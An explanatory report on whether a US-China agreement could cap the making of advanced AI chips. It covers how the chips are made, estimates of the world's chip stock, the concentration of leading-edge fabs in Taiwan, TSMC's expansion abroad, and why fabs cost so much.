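# Could the world cap the making of advanced AI chips? Fabs, Taiwan and a US-China agreement

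## How AI chips are made and what a cap could limit

An AI chip is a processor built for matrix arithmetic, which means multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Most of the work of training and running AI models is arithmetic of this kind. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100 of 2022 and the newer Blackwell series. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. The largest models need tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips working together. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all AI chips, and most of its factories are in Taiwan.

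That concentration has led some researchers and campaigners to propose limiting AI development by limiting the supply of chips, under an international agreement that would need both the United States and China. Governments could restrict how many chips factories make, how many factories there are, how advanced their processes may be, or how much computing anyone may use for a single model. These limits apply at different points in a long production chain, and they differ greatly in how they treat chips that already exist.

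### From design to data centre

Work on an AI chip begins at a design company such as Nvidia, which owns no chip factory. Its engineers decide what the chip should be able to do, work out the logic of the circuits, and use specialised software to turn that logic into a physical layout. They design the chip for one process at one fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers), because the fab supplies the rules for what its process can print. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer by Grunewald and Phenicie for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

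Mask makers then turn the layout into photomasks, stencil-like plates that carry the pattern of each layer. Chips are built on wafers, discs of very pure silicon that are 300 mm across at advanced fabs. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a mask's pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, wash away part of the coating and etch the exposed material. Repeating the cycle with other masks and materials builds up the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and then the metal wiring that connects them. For the finest layers, leading fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

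Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and a flaw at any one of them can ruin the chip. The share of chips that work is called the yield. Each step treats a whole wafer, so the industry measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process each month. AI processors are among the largest chips made, so one wafer holds only a few dozen of them.

Other factories make the memory. A processor this fast would spend most of its time waiting for data from ordinary memory, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips joined by vertical electrical connections. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it.

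Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory. Manufacturers cut the wafer into individual chips, or dies, test them, and mount the good ones beside stacks of HBM on a base that carries signals between them. TSMC calls its main version of this step CoWoS. An H100 package has room for six memory stacks around one processor, but Grunewald and Phenicie note that some versions use only five.

Packaging is the last step of chipmaking proper. Assemblers then mount the packages on circuit boards, build the boards into servers and the servers into racks, and data-centre operators add networking, cooling and power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the data centre Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, draws up to 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion.

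Chip output can grow only as fast as the supply of the scarcest input, which in late 2025 was probably memory, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A cap on any one essential input could therefore limit total output, but it would have no effect if it were set above the level that the scarcest input already allows.

### Process generations and their names

Chipmakers improve their processes in generations, or nodes, which have trade names such as "5 nm", "3 nm" and "2 nm". The numbers once referred to a real dimension on the chip, but now they are only labels. No particular part of a "3 nm" chip has to measure three nanometres, and one company's "5 nm" need not match another's. In 2021 Intel renamed a version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7". An agreement that banned processes "below 3 nm" would therefore need to define the limit by a physical measure, such as transistors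 per square millimetre, because firms could otherwise comply by renaming their processes.

Newer generations of chips fit more transistors on the same area, and each transistor takes less energy to switch, so a fab gets more computing out of each wafer and a data centre gets more out of each watt. According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020.

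Only part of that gain comes from the fab. Designers also find better ways to arrange the circuits, and they have moved to less precise arithmetic. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the bits used for each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. That source of improvement is nearly exhausted, since common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

Designers can increase a chip's computing power without a new generation of manufacturing process. The B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of the H100, though TSMC makes both on versions of its 5 nm-class process. TSMC makes most AI chips this way, according to the notes to a draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk. Much of the B200's gain comes from joining two large processor dies in one package, where the H100 has one. Per die, and so roughly per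 wafer, the gain is about 1.25 times. Anyone writing a limit on "chips" will therefore have to decide whether to count packages, dies or computing power.

### How many AI chips exist

The usual solution to this counting problem is to convert chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips sold. Google's seventh-generation TPU scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

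*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing AI agreements, cites Epoch AI for a world total of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" and attributes 1.12 million of them to China. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which relies on Epoch AI's data for the main suppliers, lists the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers bought legally. These total about 3.2 million physical chips but only about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, and only the second number is close to the paper's figure for China. The two totals differ mostly because so many of the chips were weak, including nearly 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to satisfy American export rules. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) also supports this reading. It puts Google's holdings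 at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

Epoch AI also gives "roughly 20 million" as the number of physical chips that the five largest designers had shipped by the end of 2025. The two figures can both be right if the average chip sold since 2022 was about as powerful as an H100, with the newest models offsetting many weaker ones. They will diverge as more new chips ship, because these are much more powerful than the average.

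The estimate is rough. Most of the database's 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and Epoch AI leaves out smaller designers and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. The unit also reflects only a chip's performance on paper, ignoring memory and software. An H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better at running a finished model for users because its memory is so fast.

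Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the total at the end of 2025, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that the companies rent abroad.

The world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast that any total is out of date within months. Measured in H100-equivalents, the stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. There are signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

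If the stock went from about 7 to 20 million H100-equivalents during 2025, the year's output was about 13 million. Multiplying that output by 2.5 gives about 33 million for 2026, which would bring the stock to a little over 50 million at the end of the year. This is an extrapolation, but it agrees with the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over a year that Epoch AI reported in November 2026.

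### From chips to training compute

Rules about AI models usually refer to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. This equals the number of chips multiplied by each chip's maximum speed in FLOP per second, the share of that speed reached in practice, and the length of the training run in seconds.

Take an H100 to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is close to its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. In a real training run chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so assume 40% utilisation. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds. One H100 then does

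10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP,

and some 320 of them reach 10²⁴ FLOP in those ninety days. All the inputs can move. Over a full year, about 80 chips would do. With 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the speed and the same utilisation, 160 chips would do it in ninety days.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On the same assumptions, that would take about 160,000 H100s ninety days. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 A100s, equivalent to about 7,900 H100s. The world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 had about 2,500 times the computing power of that cluster.

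Running nonstop for ninety days, those 20 million H100-equivalents could in principle perform about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is enough for about 60,000 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 120 the size of Grok 4. Nobody could use the whole stock this way, because the chips are spread across many sites and owners, and a large share are busy answering users' requests. But a thousandth of the stock would be enough for sixty runs of 10²⁴ FLOP at once.

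### Four kinds of limit

A production cap limits how many AI chips the world's fabs may make in a given period, for example 10 million H100-equivalents a year. Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. If that trend held, a cap that counted physical chips instead would let the computing power of each year's output grow about tenfold in five years. Epoch AI also reports that between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's TPUs through its partner Broadcom rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled.

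A capacity cap limits factories. For example, it could bar companies from opening another leading-edge fab or installing additional EUV machines. Existing fabs would keep running, and their owners could still make more AI chips by making fewer phone processors, which use some of the same processes. The argument for limiting factories as well as chips is that factories last longer. The treaty notes at If Anyone Builds It recommend tighter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips, on the grounds that a shipment of AI chips matters for a few years, but a country that builds up a chip industry and then leaves the agreement can go on producing chips for many more.

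Under a technology freeze, fabs could make as many chips as they like but could not adopt processes more advanced than a set generation, such as TSMC's 3 nm. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, attributes the growth of the leading ones to more chips and better chips, each contributing a factor of about 1.6 a year. A freeze would not limit the number of chips, and it would prevent only some of the improvement in each chip, because designers would keep improving their circuits and packages on the old process, as Nvidia did with the B200. The likely effect is a gradual slowdown, in which each further gain takes more silicon and electricity.

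Unlike the other three limits, the compute cap restricts what people do with chips. For example, a rule could forbid training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The cap applies equally to old and new chips, and it lets chipmakers produce as many as they can sell. Developers who can't get more chips can still train for longer, up to a point, and only a limit on use prevents that. Grunewald and Phenicie cite an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to more chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer training runs.

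Production caps, capacity caps and technology freezes affect only chips that haven't been made yet. If governments had capped production from January 2026 at the 2025 level of about 13 million H100-equivalents a year, the stock would still have grown from 20 million to about 33 million by the end of 2026 and would reach about 46 million by the end of 2027, ignoring retirements. On the recent trend, it would instead reach a little over 50 million and then roughly 135 million. The cap would slow growth by a margin that widens each year, but it would not reduce the number of chips anyone already has. Even a complete halt would have left the existing 20 million in place, mostly in American hands. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat finding existing chips and tracking new ones as separate problems that need separate measures.

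If chip production halted, developers would probably keep training frontier models on existing chips for more than four years. Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, but developers drop old chips mainly because new ones offer more computation per dollar and per watt. Under a halt there would be no new ones, so owners would have a strong reason to keep the old chips running until they failed.

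## How few leading-edge fabs there are, and where

Three companies make chips at 3 nm or better in volume: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. A fourth, the Japanese start-up Rapidus, plans to start in 2027, and no Chinese fab has reached 3 nm. In late 2026 these chips come from seven places, three of them cities in Taiwan.

| Owner | Place | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Running** | | | |
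| TSMC | Tainan, Taiwan | 3 nm | late 2022 |
| TSMC | Hsinchu, Taiwan | 2 nm | end of 2025 |
| TSMC | Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nm | end of 2025 |
| Samsung | Hwaseong, South Korea | 3 nm, 2 nm | 2022, 2025 |
| Intel | Hillsboro, Oregon, and Leixlip, Ireland | Intel 3 | 2024–25 |
| Intel | Chandler, Arizona | Intel 18A (2 nm class) | end of 2025 |
| **Under way** | | | |
| Samsung | Taylor, Texas | 2 nm | 2026 (planned) |
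| TSMC | Tainan, new fab | 3 nm | first half of 2027 |
| TSMC | Phoenix, Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | third quarter of 2027 |
| Rapidus | Chitose, Japan | 2 nm | 2027 (planned) |
| TSMC | Tainan, further new fab | 3 nm | first half of 2028 |
| TSMC | Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 3 nm | 2028 |
| TSMC | Phoenix, third fab | 2 nm, A16 | 2028–29 |
| TSMC | Phoenix, fourth fab | 2 nm or better | no date |
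| Intel | Licking County, Ohio | not settled | 2030–31 (planned) |
| **Proposed** | | | |
| Terafab (Tesla and SpaceX) | Texas | not settled | second half of 2028 (target) |
| TSMC | Brazos County, Texas | 2 nm or better | 2031 |

The dates for Samsung, Intel and Rapidus are those the companies had given by the end of 2025, so the later ones may have changed. A16 is a more advanced member of TSMC's 2 nm family. The table includes Intel 3 because of its name, though it packs transistors less densely than TSMC's 3 nm process.

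TSMC does not publish wafer starts for each site. As a rough guide, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* estimates about 20,000 wafer starts a month for a single 2 nm module. A large site holds several modules, which TSMC builds in phases and often counts as separate fabs. A capacity cap based on the number of fabs would therefore leave a lot of room for argument about what counts as one fab.

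### The processes that AI chips use

Most AI chips are made on lines at least one generation behind the newest. Nvidia's B200 is a 5 nm-class chip, and the company designed its successor, Rubin, for 3 nm. In the second quarter of 2026, AI server processors kept TSMC's 5 nm-class and 3 nm lines full, according to figures from market-research firm TrendForce in UDN's *集邦：今年晶圓代工Q2營收逼近534.9億美元續創新高* (2026). TSMC's newest process, 2 nm, earned its first revenue that quarter.

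TSMC's finance chief said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that 5 nm made up 33% of wafer revenue, 3 nm 30% and 2 nm 3%. The 2 nm share rose to 8% in the third quarter, according to Observer. TSMC is also building more 3 nm fabs because of AI demand, long after it would normally have stopped adding capacity to a process of that age. When an analyst on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) asked what was driving the demand, chief executive C.C. Wei said it was AI and high-performance computing.

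TSMC's 5 nm-class and 3 nm lines are all in a cluster of fabs at Tainan's science park, except for those in its first Arizona fab, which has made 4 nm chips since the end of 2024. So nearly all the world's AI processors start as wafers in that park or in one building in Phoenix.

AI processors also take up few wafers. Suppose a wafer yields 50 usable dies. Each B200 uses two dies, so the wafer yields 25 B200s, or about 62 H100-equivalents. The roughly 33 million H100-equivalents that recent growth implies for 2026 would then take about 530,000 wafers, or 44,000 a month, which is the output of two or three modules of the size Tom's Hardware describes. This estimate could easily be off by half, because chips differ in how much computing power they provide per wafer, but it is small compared with what TSMC can make.

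A technology freeze at 3 nm would permit almost every AI chip now on sale. A capacity cap that covered only leading-edge fabs, meaning those running the newest one or two process generations, would miss the 5 nm-class lines that make many of those chips. Switching one 20,000-wafer module from phone processors to AI processors could raise world output of AI processors by almost half, if there were enough memory and packaging.

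Counting new buildings would also miss some of the growth in advanced chip production. TSMC is converting 5 nm machines in Tainan to make 3 nm chips, and it shifts work between its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm lines when one is short of capacity.

### Taiwan's share, by three measures

Published figures for Taiwan's share of "advanced chips" range from about 70% to over 90%, in large part because they measure different things.

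Contract chipmakers, or foundries, make chips that other companies have designed. TSMC's revenue was $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which UDN gives as 72.5% of the world foundry market. Adding the roughly $3.1 billion earned by three smaller Taiwanese firms, UMC, Vanguard and PSMC, brings the Taiwanese share to 78%.

That number counts sales by the company that owns the fabs, so it includes TSMC's plants in Arizona, Japan and China. It covers every process, including some that are decades old, and leaves out the chips Intel makes for itself. TSMC's share is still rising. UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026) puts it at 70.2% a year earlier and attributes almost four-fifths of the quarter's growth among the top ten foundries to TSMC.

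Revenue gives a rough lower bound on Taiwan's share of leading-edge capacity. TSMC earned a third of its wafer revenue in that quarter, or some $12–13 billion, from 3 nm and 2 nm processes, and it made all of those wafers in Taiwan. Samsung's whole foundry business took in $3.26 billion. Even if all of that had come from 3 nm and 2 nm chips, Taiwan would have had about 80% of contract revenue at these processes. If a third of it did, which is more plausible, Taiwan's share was over 90%.

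Revenue figures probably overstate Taiwan's share of capacity, because TSMC can likely charge more per wafer than Samsung, and Intel has its own lines in Arizona, Oregon and Ireland. A reasonable guess is that Taiwan has 75–85% of physical capacity at 3 nm and better. The often-repeated figure of 92% comes from a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. It describes capacity below 10 nm in 2019, before TSMC had opened a fab in Arizona and when Intel had barely begun making such chips.

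Taiwan makes perhaps 75–85% of the world's AI chips. This share is the hardest of the three to estimate, because it depends on what TSMC's first Arizona fab makes. When TSMC announced the fab in 2020, it planned for 20,000 wafer starts a month. If a quarter of those wafers are for AI processors, Arizona already supplies about 11% of the wafers used for the world's AI chips. If half are, it supplies 23%. Samsung and Chinese fabs supply a few per cent more, and Taiwan supplies the rest.

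Nearly all of the chips made in Arizona probably still depend on Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. In January 2026 TSMC was only applying for permits to build advanced packaging facilities in Arizona, according to the transcript of its call on SemiWiki. Processors made in Phoenix have usually had to be shipped across the Pacific for this step. Taiwan's share of AI chips is therefore higher when measured by packaging than by wafers.

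### The move abroad

TSMC's largest project outside Taiwan, in Phoenix, is ahead of its earlier schedule. The company has finished the building for the second fab and is installing machines. Volume production at 3 nm should start there in the third quarter of 2027, rather than in 2028 as originally planned. (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) lists this fab as 2 nm, but TSMC said 3 nm on its own calls.) *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that machines should start arriving at the third fab in September 2027 and that workers are preparing the site for a fourth.

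The third fab will be TSMC's first outside Taiwan to make 2 nm chips. TSMC originally planned to open it before 2030, and people in the industry now expect it to open in 2028 at the earliest, as UDN's *台積電衝先進製程…台美大進擊 法人看好「技術領先、贏者全拿」優勢* reports.

In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei told analysts that the new money meant "probably additional four or more fabs" and confirmed that the number includes packaging plants, though TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) counted all four as chip fabs in its headline. He gave no schedule, saying it would depend on the market. The $265 billion is therefore a statement of intent with no end date, and most of what it would pay for cannot start making chips before the end of the decade.

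In Japan, TSMC plans to make 3 nm chips at its second Kumamoto fab from 2028. It will build in phases as demand develops, and only with Japanese government support, according to The Tribune's *TSMC plans 3nm semiconductor manufacturing at second Japan factory*.

A TSMC fab in Texas is further off. The company has applied for a tax break on a $22.6 billion campus in Brazos County, where construction could start in 2027 and commercial operation in 2031. The application does not commit TSMC to buying the land. TSMC expects to start making chips on A14, the generation after 2 nm, around 2028. Tom's Hardware points out that a Texas fab that opened with 2 nm in 2031 would therefore be at least one generation behind.

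Elon Musk's Terafab would be one county away. Musk is developing it with his companies Tesla and SpaceX, and aims for a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, though he has acknowledged that this schedule is very uncertain. Morningstar analysts estimate that TSMC's effective capacity would triple if it added a Texas cluster as large as the full Terafab, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. On that estimate, the finished Terafab would have about twice TSMC's current capacity.

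There are good reasons to doubt the date. In remarks quoted by SemiWiki, Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. Those times are for a company that already has a working process. Money is another problem, because Tesla has cut its 2026 capital spending from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion, and Tom's Hardware puts the cost of a single 2 nm module at $25–35 billion.

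TSMC is in talks about using part of the Terafab site, which would give the project the experience it lacks. But Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any such fab, and Musk says that Terafab will run its own. Terafab could produce some chips by 2030, but it could not be anywhere near the size that Morningstar describes by then.

### Taiwan's own expansion and its limits on fabs abroad

TSMC has nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging plants in progress, with 13 in Taiwan and five or six overseas. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) describes the latest addition, which should start production in the first half of 2028. TSMC expects its annual capacity for the 2 nm family to more than double in 2027. All of that increase has to come from Taiwan, since Arizona's first 2 nm fab will not have opened by then.

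TSMC's newest production is in Taiwan partly for a technical reason. The engineers who run a new line have to work closely with the ones who developed it, so TSMC reserves its land in Taiwan to expand its newest process quickly. A process can move abroad once it is stable, but by then the next one is starting up in Taiwan.

Taiwan's government wants to keep that gap. Officials have described the limit both as an "N-1" rule, under which TSMC's fabs abroad must be at least one process generation behind its newest at home, and as a stricter "N-2" rule, which requires at least two. One motive is the belief that Taiwan is safer from attack if the world depends on its chips.

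The two versions would have very different effects on Arizona. If "newest" means the newest process in volume production, then under N-1 TSMC could make 3 nm chips in Phoenix in 2027, and 2 nm chips there once A14 is in production in Taiwan, which TSMC plans for 2028. This closely fits TSMC's current timetable.

Under N-2, the second Arizona fab could not make 3 nm chips until A14 was in production, a delay of perhaps a year. The third could not make 2 nm chips until the generation after A14 was in production. TSMC's last two steps, from 3 nm to 2 nm and from 2 nm to A14, took about three years each, so the third fab would have to wait until roughly 2031.

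If Taiwan's government counted from the newest process in development instead, even N-2 would allow 3 nm abroad now. The wording of the rule could therefore move the date of the first 2 nm production at TSMC's American fabs by about three years. TSMC can meet its published schedule only if Taiwan applies one of the looser readings. That seems more likely than a strict reading, because Washington is pressing for more production in the United States.

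### How concentrated production will be in 2030

By Wei's figures, a fab takes three to five years from the start of construction to full output, so it must break ground by the end of 2027 to be fully running by the end of 2030. The third Arizona fab, begun in April 2025, should be fully running by then, and the fourth might be. The Texas campus will not be, and neither will most of what the additional $100 billion is meant to pay for.

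TSMC planned for Arizona to have 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and better once it had six fabs there. According to UDN, Wei has since said that this target will be hard to reach because Taiwan is expanding faster and Arizona has too few workers and strict air-pollution rules.

The first two Arizona fabs make 4 nm and 3 nm chips, so the 30% would have to come from the other four, at about 7.5 percentage points each. If Taiwan's capacity reaches the level the plan assumed, and one or two of those four fabs are at full output at the end of 2030, Arizona will have 10–18% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and better. Taiwan will have nearly all of the rest.

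Including 3 nm changes the estimate only slightly. It adds the second Arizona fab and Kumamoto outside Taiwan, and Tainan's existing lines and two new fabs inside it. That probably leaves 80–88% of TSMC's capacity at 3 nm and better in Taiwan. If Samsung, Intel, Rapidus and Terafab together have 15–20% of the world's capacity at those nodes, Taiwan has 64–75%, about ten points less than today. The assumption about TSMC's rivals is the weakest, because Intel and Samsung could end up with far more customers than they have now, or with fewer.

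AI chip production could move out of Taiwan faster than fab capacity as a whole. AI chips need few wafers, their buyers are mostly American, and TSMC is building in Arizona because those buyers asked it to. Two or three full modules in Phoenix could have made all the AI processors the world needed in 2026. If anything like the recent trend continues, demand will be much higher by 2030, but the United States would still have a sizeable supply of its own, provided that packaging moves there too.

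Chips at 3 nm and better would then be made in five jurisdictions: Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan and Ireland. China could become a sixth. A production cap is conceivable with so few governments involved, but the United States and China could not impose one by restricting only the fabs on their own territory, because most of the fabs would still be in Taiwan.

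## Why leading-edge fabs cost so much

A fab for 2 nm chips costs tens of billions of dollars, most of it for machines. That price has driven nearly every chipmaker away from the leading edge. Cost might therefore limit chip production without any treaty, or at least keep production from spreading if governments imposed a limit.

### Rock's law

Under Rock's law, as described in Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025), the cost of building a fab doubles every four years. *5 Commandments* (Ross, 2003) applies the same rate to the machines inside the fab. Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder best known for observing that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, credited the rule to Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel.

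For a long time, machine prices rose even faster than that. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that a piece of equipment cost about $12,000 when Intel opened in 1968, and he expected one to cost $12 million within a couple of years. That thousandfold rise over 29 years would mean prices doubled roughly every three years.

The table below lists published costs for whole fabs, not adjusted for inflation. The figures for the 1990s come from Moore and from Microprocessor Report (1993), a trade newsletter. Those for 2003 to 2017 come from Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on how states could slow computing by regulating fabs. The last figure is an estimate by Tom's Hardware. A micron is 1,000 nm.

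| Date | Fab | Cost, not adjusted for inflation | Wafer starts a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1990 | 0.8 micron | $0.2–0.3 billion | about 21,700 |
| 1995 | 0.25 micron | over $2 billion | about 21,700 |
| 1996 (forecast) | Intel, Arizona, 0.35 micron | $0.8 billion before first output | not stated |
| 1998 (forecast) | 0.18 micron | $3 billion | about 21,700 |
| 2003 | typical new fab | $2 billion | not stated |
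| 2007 | Intel Fab 32 | $3 billion | not stated |
| 2012 | TSMC Fab 15 | over $9.3 billion | not stated |
| 2017 (estimate) | 7 nm | $10–12 billion | not stated |
| 2017 (estimate) | 5 nm | $14–18 billion | not stated |
| 2026 (estimate) | 2 nm module | $25–35 billion | 20,000 |

Only the rows that state a capacity can be compared fairly, and those fabs are all about the same size. The cost of a fab this size rose roughly eightfold between about 1990 and 1995, much faster than under Rock's law. From 1995 to 2026 it rose about fifteenfold, doubling every eight years. If Rock's law had held since 1995, the 2 nm module would cost about $430 billion.

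Consumer prices in the United States have roughly doubled since 1995, so the real cost of capacity per wafer has risen about sevenfold. Wafers have also grown from 200 mm to 300 mm across, which gives them 2.25 times the area, so the real cost per square centimetre of silicon has risen about threefold.

Fab costs did not rise steadily. In 1995, Moore thought chipmakers had little room left to offset more expensive machines by running them more efficiently. Yet VLSI Research, a market-research firm, put the price of a fab at $2 billion in 2003, the same as in the late 1990s. According to Ross's article, quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*, throughput had risen from about 20 wafers an hour in the early 1990s to 40 or 50.

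In *Semiconductor Wafer Fab Cost escalation a threat?* (2010), Hutcheson of VLSI Research argued that soaring fab costs were a myth, partly because headline prices are for fabs of very different sizes. His example was an $8.5 billion Toshiba memory fab planned to process 240,000 wafers a month. That is about $3.5 billion per 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity, which is what memory makers had been paying for ten years. He also found that depreciation per wafer, meaning the cost of the fab spread over the wafers it processes, had been flat for 20 years.

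His warning about size is a good reason to distrust the middle rows of the table, but the flat trend has ended for processors. A 2 nm module costs about ten times what Moore forecast in 1998 for a fab of that size.

Hutcheson also dismissed a forecast that a fab would cost $100 billion, unless somebody chose to build one that large. TSMC is now doing something close to that. By Tom's Hardware's estimate, four modules on one site would cost $100–140 billion, and TSMC's plans for Arizona total $265 billion.

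### Where the money goes

TSMC's filing for its proposed Texas campus lists $8.60 billion for buildings and $14.02 billion, or 62% of the total, for tools, machinery and equipment. The second category includes power, cleanroom, water and gas systems as well as chipmaking machines.

A fab spends so much on machines because each wafer passes through them hundreds of times. When a new process adds layers, each wafer needs more passes, so the fab needs more machines to finish the same number of wafers. Moore attributed the rising cost of fabs to these extra layers and the rising price of each machine. A typical fab has 1,200 multimillion-dollar machines, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, and the EUV machines are the most expensive.

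Quartz (2026) puts the building at 20–30% of a plant's cost. It cites an estimate that air handling, exhaust and ultra-pure water systems account for close to two-thirds of the building's cost, compared with less than 20% for a house. In Texas, the building's share is higher, at 38%, probably because the cost of the first fab on an empty site includes utility buildings that later fabs can share.

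TSMC would pay for the building in 2027–2029 and spend about 65% of the tool budget in 2030, a year before the fab opened. A company can therefore stop partway and save most of the cost. Intel did this in January 2014, when it halted Fab 42 after about $1 billion of construction.

The filing's total of $22.6 billion is below the Tom's Hardware estimate for a 20,000-wafer module. The Texas fab may have less capacity than that, or the estimate may be too high. We can't tell which, because the filing doesn't give the fab's capacity.

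### Why small fabs lose money

A module that starts 20,000 wafers a month processes 1.2 million in five years, a common period for writing off chipmaking machines. At the middle of the estimated price range, the capital cost is

$30 billion ÷ 1.2 million = $25,000 a wafer.

The cost per wafer ranges from about $21,000 to $29,000. If the fab runs at half capacity, the same spending is spread over 600,000 wafers, and the cost doubles from $25,000 to $50,000 per wafer. These figures are somewhat too high because buildings last longer than five years. If a quarter of the money goes on buildings that last twenty years, the cost per wafer falls to about $20,000 at full capacity and $40,000 at half capacity.

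Suppose customers will pay $40,000 for a wafer. On the simpler five-year figures, a full fab has $15,000 per wafer left for materials, power, staff and profit. A half-empty fab loses $10,000 per wafer even before paying for materials, power and staff.

A small fab would leave many machines idle, much as a half-empty one does, because it needs at least one of every kind and some kinds process wafers much faster than others. Moore gave his costs for 5,000 wafers a week because that made a "reasonably balanced" fab. Developing the process also costs the same however many wafers the expense is spread over. In the 0.8-micron fabs that Microprocessor Report described, process development and other overheads made up about a third of the cost of a wafer, as much as equipment depreciation.

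Once a fab is built, the capital is already spent, so its owner gains by running it as long as the price of its chips covers materials, power and staff. High capital costs therefore discourage new fabs but do little to close existing ones. A production cap that halved a fab's output would double the capital cost of each wafer, unless the owner could use the idle machines to make other kinds of chips.

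### From twenty manufacturers to three

*Slowing Moore's Law* gives a 2012 count of 20 manufacturers at 130 nm but only five at 22 and 20 nm. Three companies now manufacture at 3 nm or better. Each generation raised the sales a company needed to keep a new fab running at full capacity, and companies that couldn't sell that much stayed on older processes or stopped making their own chips.

GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, had revenue of $3.5 billion in 2010. Its chief executive estimated in 2017 that a 7 nm fab would cost $10–12 billion, and the company gave up on 7 nm the following year. AMD used to make its own processors, but the cost of a German fab contributed to its financial troubles, and it now only designs chips.

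The remaining chipmakers benefited when others left. Albrecht, Manne, Teece and Zúñiga, in an analysis summarised by Conversable Economist, point out that a foundry can keep its machines busier than a company that makes only its own chips, because it serves many designers whose busy periods differ. It can also spread its research costs across all those customers. Orders from designers such as Nvidia help TSMC pay for its next manufacturing process.

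Cheap labour gives newcomers little advantage. In a 2005 analysis quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*, Brown and Linden put labour at less than 10% of costs in American 300 mm fabs.

### Would production scatter under regulation?

Branwen argues that if governments restricted large fabs, producers couldn't afford to move to smaller ones, which are harder to control. Chipmaking gets cheaper with scale and with experience, because workers learn to avoid more defects as they process more wafers. Small fabs would lose both advantages, so chips would cost more and progress would slow, as the regulators intended.

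This is convincing for ordinary chips, whose makers compete on price, but much less so for AI chips, because the fab accounts for so little of what their buyers spend. If a wafer yields 25 of Nvidia's B200s, as assumed earlier, a capital cost of $25,000 per wafer comes to $1,000 per B200, or $400 per H100-equivalent. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, so the fab's capital cost is less than 1% of that. Even this is an overestimate, because TSMC makes the B200 on an older and cheaper process than 2 nm.

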